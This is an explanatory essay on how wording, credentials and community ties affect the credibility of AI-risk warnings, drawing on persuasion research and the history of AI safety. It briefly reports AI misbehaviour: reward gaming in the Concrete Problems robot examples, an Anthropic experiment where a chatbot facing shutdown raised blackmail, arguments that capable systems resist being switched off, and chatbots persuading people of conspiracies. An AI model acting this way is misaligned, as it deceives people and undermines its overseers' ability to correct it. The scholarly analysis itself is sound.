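# Expert and Community Messengers on AI Risk: Credibility, Persuasion and Honest Framing

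## Expert and community ways of talking about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. The term covers wrong medical diagnoses and biased hiring as well as much larger dangers. The most disputed of these larger dangers is that AI systems might one day escape human control. The public hears warnings about it in two kinds of language. Expert language uses the vocabulary, evidence and format customary in scientific institutions and in research on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Community language developed online among the people who first raised the subject. Its terms include "x-risk", short for existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe loss of human control over the future), and "p(doom)", a speaker's own estimate of the probability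 of such a disaster.

Anyone who issues a warning has a practical interest in whether the choice of language or speaker changes how much people believe it. The question is also ethical, since a message can persuade by misleading. Few experiments on this question have used AI risk as the subject. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on climate change, health and persuasion in general, and applies to AI only by inference.

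### What the warning claims

Developers of a modern AI system choose an objective, in effect a score, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. They do not write out its behaviour step by step. The system can therefore score well without doing what they intended, and this requires neither malice nor consciousness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on finding no mess, it might disable its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. If it is rewarded for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective does not take the vase into account.

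Getting from a broken vase to a loss of human control takes more argument. The system has to be more capable than its supervisors and resist correction. Those who worry about this expect resistance because a machine cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a capable enough machine would have reason to prevent this, whatever its goal. The support for these steps is uneven. Engineers regularly encounter badly specified objectives, but it is an extrapolation to say that a future system would fail in the same way on a vast scale and beyond recovery, and competent people disagree about it.

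### From a mailing list to governments

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a coming catastrophe, "the dominance of the machine", in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. But the people who made a lasting project of this concern began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-educated researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. A year later he started SL4, a mailing list about machines far more intelligent than people, according to Futures Garden's *Rationalists* (2026), a primer hostile to the movement it describes. The discussion later moved to the blog Overcoming Bias, which Rao's *EA Safety* (2026) dates to about 2006–07, and in 2009 to LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded.

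The rationalist community is the network around that forum. Its members study the systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgement, and they try to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them when evidence comes in. Habits like quoting one's p(doom) come from this practice. Effective altruism (EA) is a neighbouring movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. An AFP explainer, The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, traces EA to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance makes no difference to the duty to save a life. It also traces the movement to two organisations, GiveWell, which has assessed charities since 2007, and Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched in 2009 to persuade people to give away a tenth of their income. The movement took up AI later, out of concern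 for the long-run future.

EA and AI safety are distinct movements, though their memberships overlap heavily. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for years received much more of EA's money than AI has (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). EA donors nevertheless dominate AI safety funding. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

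The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument academic standing. In 2003 he published a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Institutions were forming around the same time. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a Cambridge research centre that the astrophysicist Martin Rees co-founded in 2012, the Future of Life Institute, an open letter from AI researchers, and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk.

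Many scientists still avoided discussing long-term AI risk. In *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute podcast, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks cover only short-term issues. The idea's origins were part of the reason. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

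*Concrete Problems*, which appeared the same summer with contributors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was a deliberate answer to this. Olah (2016) announced it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and divides them into five problems that researchers could start testing immediately. On superintelligent machines, Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to have a productive discussion. They listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community", apart from their own work, but acknowledged that informal posts by two of them had helped inspire the paper.

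Amodei and colleagues changed the evidence and much of the subject, as well as the vocabulary, when they put community concerns into expert language. A robot breaking a vase is a different event from the end of human control, and they said plainly that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge. Because they made these changes together, we cannot tell which one led computer scientists to receive the paper more warmly. MIRI was also learning to use expert language. Taylor et al. (2016), writing for the institute, discussed much the same long-term worry in terms of machine-learning systems and guarantees on their error rates.

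After that the subject spread quickly. AI companies hired safety researchers, governments set up offices to test AI systems, and in 2023 a large group of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. By 2026 the movement was prominent enough for the White House to attack EA by name. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that, after a decade in which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on winning over elite institutions, safety groups had begun to address the public directly by paying YouTube and TikTok creators to carry the message.

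### One claim, three ways

Suppose a researcher believes there is about a one-in-ten chance that, before 2100, people will permanently lose control of AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. On LessWrong she might write:

> I put about 10% on misalignment x-risk before 2100, where we train a mesa-optimizer that ends up with goals we never intended, and we lose control for good. Staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so I don't expect the system to let us correct it.

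In a scientific report:

> We estimate a probability of about 0.1 that, before 2100, advanced AI systems will pursue objectives their developers did not intend and that humans will permanently lose control of them. Agents trained by reinforcement learning already exploit errors in their reward functions.

And to a stranger on a train:

> I think there's about a one in ten chance that before 2100 we'll build AI that goes after things its makers never meant it to, and that we'll lose control of it for good. Its makers train it, a bit like a dog, rather than programming its aims in, so they can't be sure what it has learned.

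The obvious difference is vocabulary. "Misalignment" is a mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions, and a "mesa-optimizer" is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its training rewarded. The evidence also differs. The forum post makes a general argument about what any goal-seeking machine would do. The report cites something researchers have observed in existing systems, though on a far smaller scale than the event it predicts. The remark on the train uses an analogy, which makes the idea easier to grasp but no more likely. If readers found the report most convincing, they might be responding to the observation rather than the register.

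The phrasings also imply different speakers, who are respectively an insider talking to insiders, a research team, and a fellow passenger. "We estimate" suggests that a team followed a method. If the 0.1 is one person's hunch, the phrase makes it sound more authoritative than it is, even though 0.1 and "one in ten" are the same number.

The claim and the stated confidence have to stay fixed. All three versions name the same event (permanent loss of control), deadline and probability. If the forum post had said "p(doom)" instead, many readers would have taken it to mean extinction, which is a narrower event and so cannot be more probable than the one she meant.

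When practitioners simplify a claim about AI risk, they tend to change it more than they notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports advice that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave to a room of content creators. He told them that nobody outside the field understands "mesa-optimizers", and that he gets people talking by saying "I think we might all die". His version is clearer, but it replaces a term for a mechanism with a statement about an outcome, and "might" could mean a one per cent chance or a sixty per cent chance. At the same event, the YouTube creator Drew Spartz described a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot that faced a shutdown raised blackmail as a way of preventing it. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his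 account it reached 10 million views. Blackmail and murder are different acts, so the new title makes a different claim, and the view count doesn't measure how many viewers believed it.

### Why "expert" and "amateur" do not divide the speakers

Yudkowsky, with his forum and no university training, fits the image of an amateur, but hardly anyone else in this history does. Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord were at Oxford, and *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by an insider, describes the founders of both movements as largely academics and people with technical jobs in industry. Even so, AI researchers held them in low regard for a long time. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe".

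People then began to move between the two groups. Paul Christiano, one of the *Concrete Problems* team, worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dario Amodei, listed first on the same paper, now runs Anthropic. In the other direction, Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist at Berkeley, took up the argument about uncontrollable machines and founded a research centre on it in 2016. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* makes a similar point from an outsider's perspective, arguing that rationalists and effective altruists are everywhere among both those building AI and those raising the alarm.

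In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the sociologists Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the group's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that the overlapping circles around EA, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, whose members are spread across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. An older definition, quoted in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), reserves the term for professionals with "recognised expertise and competence" in their domain. The public quarrel is roughly about whether the group meets this older definition. Few people doubt that it shares values and methods, but critics question whether outsiders should recognise its expertise, because much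 of its work bypasses peer review (vetting by independent specialists) and relies on trust and personal reputation, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the findings.

A study of this kind shows how a community holds together, but not what share of the people who publish on AI safety belong to it. Conference records help with that question. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched twelve major AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or on AI ethics, the research tradition concerned with bias, fairness and other present harms. Almost half, 2,874, were purely about safety. Thousands of researchers therefore work on safety in mainstream venues, and because the count includes topics such as robustness to unfamiliar data, many of them may never have read LessWrong.

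The same data are evidence against a single expert view. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. I would not rely on the exact figure, because they sorted papers by keyword, with a language model as a second filter, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields. Still, a newspaper that writes "experts warn" could be quoting either group, and the two disagree about which dangers deserve attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

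### Five things that vary together

A reader might believe Russell's interview with the journal *Science* more than a Yudkowsky post on LessWrong because of Russell's phrasing, his professorship, his university, his not seeming like a member of an online subculture, or the particular danger he chose to discuss. These factors are confounds for one another because they vary together, and any of them could explain the difference in belief. A survey experiment can separate their effects by randomly giving respondents versions of a text that differ in one respect at a time.

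Wording is the choice among ways of stating the same claim, such as the three versions above, when the evidence is also the same. Credentials are the degrees, publications, prizes and positions that people take as signs of competence. A speaker's wording can change while their credentials stay the same, as when a professor says "p(doom)" on a podcast.

Affiliation is the employer, funder or organisation a speaker is tied to. It is easy to confuse with credentials because a job at a leading AI company counts as both. The job suggests that the speaker knows the technology, and it also gives the speaker a financial interest in what people think of it. When Ladish left Anthropic, he kept the credential but lost some or all of the financial interest.

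Community membership means being a rationalist or an effective altruist, or being perceived as one. Perceived membership can differ from actual membership, and audiences can react only to what they perceive. Amodei distances himself from effective altruism, for example, but press coverage still connects him with it through his family and his company.

A speaker's topic is the danger they choose to warn about. A researcher may believe both that AI will displace workers and that it could end human control, and may truthfully talk about either. If an audience accepts the warning about jobs more readily, that is evidence about jobs as a subject, but it doesn't show how the same audience would have received the other warning from the same person in the same words.

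## What credibility is and when it depends on the speaker

Credibility is psychologists' term for an audience's judgement of a speaker. Credentials, affiliation and community membership can all affect belief by changing this judgement, as can wording that makes the speaker sound like a scientist or a member of a subculture. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) describes two classic components of credibility. Perceived competence is whether the speaker seems able to make valid statements on the topic, and perceived honesty is whether the speaker seems willing to pass on what is correct. An audience may grant one without the other, for example when an AI company's chief scientist seems expert but evasive, or a worried neighbour seems sincere but ill-informed.

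Credibility is how trustworthy a speaker seems to an audience. The Annenberg Public Policy Center measures it when it asks Americans how they see AI scientists, but the answers do not show whether the scientists deserve trust. That depends on how competent and honest they are. A swindler may have more credibility than a careful researcher with an odd manner. Even a speaker who deserves trust can be wrong, as when a competent and honest geologist misjudges an eruption.

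Persuasion is a change in what the audience believes, and credibility is only one possible cause of it. A persuasive message can be false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with a chatbot about conspiracy theories they were unsure of, and found that it could persuade people to believe them. A clear message is not automatically credible either. Huschens and colleagues showed 606 people encyclopedia-style texts by Wikipedia's editors or by ChatGPT. Readers found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, but rated the two kinds about equally for competence and trustworthiness.

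### The same article under two names

To isolate the effect of the speaker, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students identical articles under different names. The articles covered four controversies, including whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Some students read the submarine article with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer named as its source at the end, and others read it with *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, named instead. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either source could plausibly have written either version. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 93.7 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3 per cent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

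Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted those in which it moved away. The net figure was 23.0 per cent under the trusted names and 6.6 per cent under the distrusted ones. Students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84.0 and 81.5 per cent of quiz answers correct, but they were less willing to accept a distrusted source's conclusion.

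Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12 and 14 per cent. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because readers stop connecting an argument with its author before they forget the argument. Students who had disagreed with a distrusted source were the most likely to forget its name. Straight after reading, 93.4 per cent of them could name it, but only 55.3 per cent could a month later. Hovland and Weiss did not expect the effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that people think of one whenever they think of the other, as may be the case with Yudkowsky and human extinction.

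The main results come from only the 61 students who attended all three sessions. No group read an unsigned article, so the experiment cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. The effect also varied by topic. On submarines the net change in opinion was 36 per cent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, while on cinemas a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. With 25 to 36 students per source on each topic, that difference may be chance, but it may also be because anyone could form a view about the future of cinemas, while hardly any history student could check a claim about submarine reactors.

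### When people lean on the speaker

By the 1970s psychologists had run many more such experiments, with conflicting results. Expert speakers were more persuasive than non-experts in some, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, offered a theory of when each result should occur. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about the arguments that bear on an issue. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation (whether the issue affects them, for instance) and ability (whether they can follow the message, know the subject and are free of distraction).

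People who are both motivated and able to think through a message weigh its arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. People who lack either the motivation or the ability rely more on simple cues such as the speaker's expertise, which is the peripheral route. Most cases fall between these extremes. A reader who cares about an issue but lacks the knowledge to judge it still has to rely on the speaker. Petty and Cacioppo also held that opinions formed by weighing arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than those formed from cues.

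The theory has a well-known experimental test. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory final-year examination. They varied three things independently:

- when the examination would begin: the following year, so that the students might have to sit it, or in ten years
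- who had written the report behind the recording: a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school
- how good its eight arguments were: statistics and other data, or mostly quotations, opinion and anecdotes.

The commission won significantly more agreement than the school class only among students whom the examination would not affect. For those who might have to sit it, the quality of the arguments mattered more. The first finding only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but other experiments point the same way. Chaiken (1980) found that a likeable speaker swayed uninvolved readers more than involved ones. In Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, sports celebrities influenced students' opinions of a product more when the students had little stake in it.

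Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman also asked students to rate how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. Students gave the commission 6.8 and the school class 5.7. They rated the author 7.6 when the arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak, a much larger gap. They were judging expertise more from the text than from who was said to have written it. Better evidence in a warning about AI may therefore also make its author seem more expert.

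Not everyone accepts the division into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single process in which a speaker's expertise and an argument are the same kind of evidence. Stiff reviewed earlier experiments in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* and preferred a model based on the capacity of human attention. In either model, a speaker's influence can still vary with what the audience knows and cares about.

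The elaboration likelihood model implies that who is speaking about AI risk should matter a good deal to most of the public, because "before 2100" is even further off than an examination in ten years and few people can assess a claim about how a training process shapes a system's goals. Machine-learning researchers should be less influenced by the speaker. Both predictions come from experiments on other subjects.

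### A chatbot introduced as an expert

Recent experiments with chatbots allow a closer test, because researchers can keep the source of the arguments the same and change only what people believe about it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent and was still lower two months later. In *Just the facts*, the same researchers varied features of the conversation across eight groups, and most changes made little difference. People may still have been persuaded because they saw a machine as impartial.

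*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on how it is introduced. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, some other belief that most experts would reject. They then had a two-round exchange with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the belief. The researchers introduced it to some participants as an AI tool and to others as an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference.

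Boissin and colleagues also report that the data favoured a model that left out both the label and the chatbot's tone by about 518,000 to one. That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because the other model had six extra terms for label, tone and their combinations.

The result fits the elaboration likelihood model. Participants were defending their own beliefs, so they had a reason to pay attention, and the arguments they got addressed those beliefs. Speakers should matter least under these conditions. But the labels may also have been too weak. Boissin and colleagues never stated that the "expert" was human. In their closing comments, 45 per cent of the expert group wrote as if it was human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5 against 42.7 per cent), though the finding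 held after a correction for this.

The results have a larger limitation when applied to warnings about AI. An AI tool and an expert are both respectable sources, and no participant thought they were arguing with a distrusted one such as *Pravda*. Equal results for the two therefore do not show that a distrusted speaker would do as well.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI was more persuasive when people thought it was human. The 554 British and American participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and debated them with Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic. Compared with a group that chatted about the fire service, confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. The supposed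 person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and it made no difference which. None of these roles implies medical knowledge, so perceived competence is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Participants saw the "human" as more neutral, and those who saw more neutrality changed their minds more.

That fits poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, since a theory about COVID-19 probably mattered more to these people than, say, the Kennedy assassination did to participants in the original study. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about an answer may treat the speaker as additional evidence rather than as a shortcut. However, they excluded 87 people who doubted that the "human" was real and had no corresponding group to exclude from the AI condition. The people who remained in the human condition may have been the most trusting, which could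 explain some or all of the difference.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether casting doubt on a speaker's neutrality makes it less persuasive. They asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. On a five-point scale, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who had read the strongest warning. People who got the warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply ignoring the chatbot as people using a mental shortcut might.

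In these three experiments, changing the supposed speaker reduced the persuasive effect by between zero and about two-fifths. The arguments produced most of the effect, but participants got two or three rounds of argument tailored to them. A newspaper report of a warning about AI may contain one sentence of argument or none. The speaker probably matters more there, although none of these experiments tested that.

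### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

It may sound lazy to judge a warning by who gives it. For a listener who cannot check the argument it is reasonable, and probability theory shows how far it should go. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. Her odds are 1 to 9. When she hears a warning, she should multiply these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

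new odds = old odds × P(warning if real) / P(warning if not real)

If a speaker would give the warning with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A listener who starts at 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. The warning raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent. The numbers here and in the table are invented for illustration, and the listener in the table always starts at 10 per cent.

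| Who gives the warning | Probability of warning if real | Probability of warning if not real | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An informed speaker | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| A speaker who gains by alarm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% |
| A speaker who pays a price for warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |
| Two informed speakers, judging independently | 0.8 each | 0.2 each | 16 | 64% |
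| An informed speaker and someone who only repeats her | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |

Competence and honesty both affect the ratio. A speaker with no competence cannot tell danger from safety and is equally likely to warn in either case, so the ratio is 1 and her warning should not change the listener's belief. The same is true of a dishonest speaker who would give the warning whatever she believed. A speaker who merely profits from alarm falls in between. She may be right, but her warning is weak evidence because she would often give it even if she saw no danger.

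A warning can be stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it, as when an employee resigns from an AI company to speak out. She is less likely to speak even if the danger is real, but she would hardly ever do so if it were not. Her silence, however, is poor evidence of safety, because fear of the loss could explain it. If the informed speaker in the table's first row says nothing, the listener's estimate of the probability of danger should fall from 10 per cent to about 3. If a speaker who would lose something by warning says nothing, it should fall only to about 7.

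Multiplying the ratios for two speakers is correct only if they reached their views separately. Real cases often lie between the last two rows. Suppose the second speaker has an even chance of copying the first and otherwise judges for himself. Once the first has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, so his warning has a ratio of 1.5. The two warnings together raise the listener's estimate of the danger's probability to 40 per cent. This matters for a community whose members read the same forums and rely on one another's judgement. A hundred signatures from such a group, or from professors who all rely on one paper, are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate assessments.

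On this arithmetic, replacing "p(doom)" with "probability of catastrophe" should not change how much a listener believes if both refer to the same event, unless she can learn something about the speaker from the wording, such as how much he knows or whose views he may be repeating. She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already examined the argument, the speaker's belief in it adds less than the table suggests.

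The table shows what a listener should do if she knows the ratios. In practice, listeners have to guess the ratios from cues such as a name, a job title or a turn of phrase, and only an experiment can show how they interpret those cues.

### An experiment on warnings about AI

None of the experiments above was about AI risk. To run one that was, researchers could write the same warning in expert and in community language, keeping the event, deadline, probability and evidence fixed. They could recruit a real researcher who has a university post, belongs to the effective altruism movement and stands behind both versions. They would then decide at random, separately for each reader, whether to reveal her name, her post and her membership. Two wordings and three pieces of information, each present or absent, make sixteen versions, all of them true. DiGiuseppe and Robison also took care to use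 true statements. Their strongest warning correctly told Republicans that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given money to Democrats, and correctly told Democrats that he had donated to Donald Trump's inauguration.

The researcher should not be famous, because readers who recognised her name would make their own assumptions about her job and community. Some will guess anyway, and may assume that anyone who writes "p(doom)" belongs to the rationalist community. So after the main questions, the survey team should ask readers who they thought the speaker was, and how competent and how honest she seemed. The survey also needs a group that reads no warning, so that the team can tell whether any of the sixteen versions changed anyone's mind, as well as how the versions compare with each other.

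The experiment should measure four outcomes separately:

- **Attention.** Some participants would choose what to read from a list of headlines and authors. The rest would read an assigned version, because otherwise the people who chose a warning might differ from those who avoided it.
- **Belief.** Participants would give their own probability for the event in the warning, before and after reading.
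- **Policy support.** They would say whether they favour a specific measure, such as compulsory safety tests for new AI systems.
- **Action.** They would have the chance to do something at a cost to themselves, such as donating part of their fee.

A version that does well on one of these may do badly on another. Asking again after four weeks would show whether the speaker's effect fades, as it did at Yale.

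By the standard formula, such a study would need about 3,100 readers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the two wordings. A more interesting question is whether community language reduces an unknown writer's credibility more than a professor's. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between those two reductions would take about four times as many readers, or some 12,500.

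## Technical terms, community terms and everyday words

Speakers can change the wording of a warning, for example by dropping the term "p(doom)", more easily than they can change their credentials, employer or subject. But people who rewrite a warning for a new audience usually change its content too, which makes it hard to tell whether the audience is reacting to the wording or the content.

### What machine-learning researchers liked in 2022

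Vael Gates, who had interviewed about a hundred AI researchers on the risks of the technology, ran a pilot survey in 2022 with Collin Burns to find out which introductions to AI safety such people prefer. They approached randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences of the year before. The 28 who took part rated essays and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. Taking the three ratings together, they preferred the material in this order:

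1. *More Is Different for AI*, blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley
2. *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, a talk by Gates about the interviews
3. *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on natural-language processing (NLP)
4. *Frequent arguments about alignment*, by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
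5. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, by Stuart Russell
6. *Current work in AI Alignment*, a talk by Paul Christiano
7. *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, by Ajeya Cotra
8. *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith

Bowman's essay and Gates's talk were nearly level, as were Schulman's and Russell's essays. Effective altruists tend to like the last three pieces. Gates and Burns like them too, but concluded that such material may not work on machine-learning researchers. They recommended more short technical primers and more lists of problems researchers could start on immediately. Amodei and colleagues had offered such a list in *Concrete Problems* six years earlier.

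Several complaints recurred in the written comments. Respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fears. None of these complaints was about vocabulary, so just replacing "x-risk" with "catastrophic failure" would not have addressed any of them.

The ranking has the same problem. A commenter on Gates's post pointed out that Steinhardt's winning series hardly explains AI risk until part of its last instalment, and that an article on another subject might have won. The series is mainly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow, while Carlsmith's talk, which came last, is about existential risk throughout. Respondents may have preferred the less alarming claim. (Whether it is honest to start with uncontroversial points and raise the alarming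 ones later is a separate question.) Gates and Burns also did not ask whether any of the pieces had changed respondents' minds, and people can like an essay and agree with it without changing what they think or do.

They also left each author's name on the work, so Steinhardt's professorship may have helped him. Two placings don't fit that explanation well. Gates is not an AI researcher and came second, though respondents probably knew that Gates was running the survey and paying them. Christiano is an AI researcher who worked on *Concrete Problems* with Steinhardt and Schulman, but came sixth. Respondents who complained about philosophy also put Steinhardt first, which is odd because his series defends thought experiments as a guide to future systems. Perhaps they will accept philosophy from a colleague. Showing some readers Carlsmith's argument under Steinhardt's name would test this, but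 it would also deceive them.

With only 28 respondents, chance could account for some of the ranking. Even if everyone rated every piece, a survey of this size could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between two pieces. The answers also date from around ChatGPT's release, and researchers' views of AI have shifted a good deal since.

### Who knows the term "instrumental convergence"

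A community term may fail simply because the audience has never met it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is a means to some other goal, and the theory is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. Staying switched on, as in the imaginary LessWrong post, is one example. Getting more computing power is another, because it would help a machine built to forecast the weather as much as one built to make paperclips, so either might try to do it.

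Field's abstract reports that 21 per cent of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. Yet 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", so most of them evidently did not need the term to reach that view. The statement is also easy to agree with. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

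People can also accept the idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent agreed despite being unfamiliar with the term.

It is also normal for specialists not to know each other's vocabulary. Field included four terms from ordinary machine learning for comparison, and about two-fifths of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization" and with "Markov random fields", both of which come up in university courses. The least familiar term was "coherent extrapolated volition", which came from the rationalist community. It is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and 77 per cent of respondents had at most heard of it.

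Field found that respondents who knew the safety terms worried more, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

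People who already worry about AI may read the literature and pick up its vocabulary, so the correlation does not show that teaching people the term would make them worry. A third factor could also produce both the worry and the familiarity with the term. About 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI risk. They naturally knew the terms, and they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. A small group with extreme answers to both questions could by itself produce much of a correlation this size. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

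Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than the correlation. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. The texts were a passage from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about other dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that mentioned neither existential risk nor superhuman AI. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field could not show that any text had an effect. With 87 people divided among four texts, only a large effect would have been detectable, and none of the texts taught safety terminology. To find out what learning a term does, researchers would have to teach it to a random half of a sample and explain the same idea to the other half without naming it.

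Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, although his essay had come fifth of eight in 2022. Each ranking depends on which other texts were included. Some of the earlier objections also came up again. One respondent wrote of the text they had been given, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

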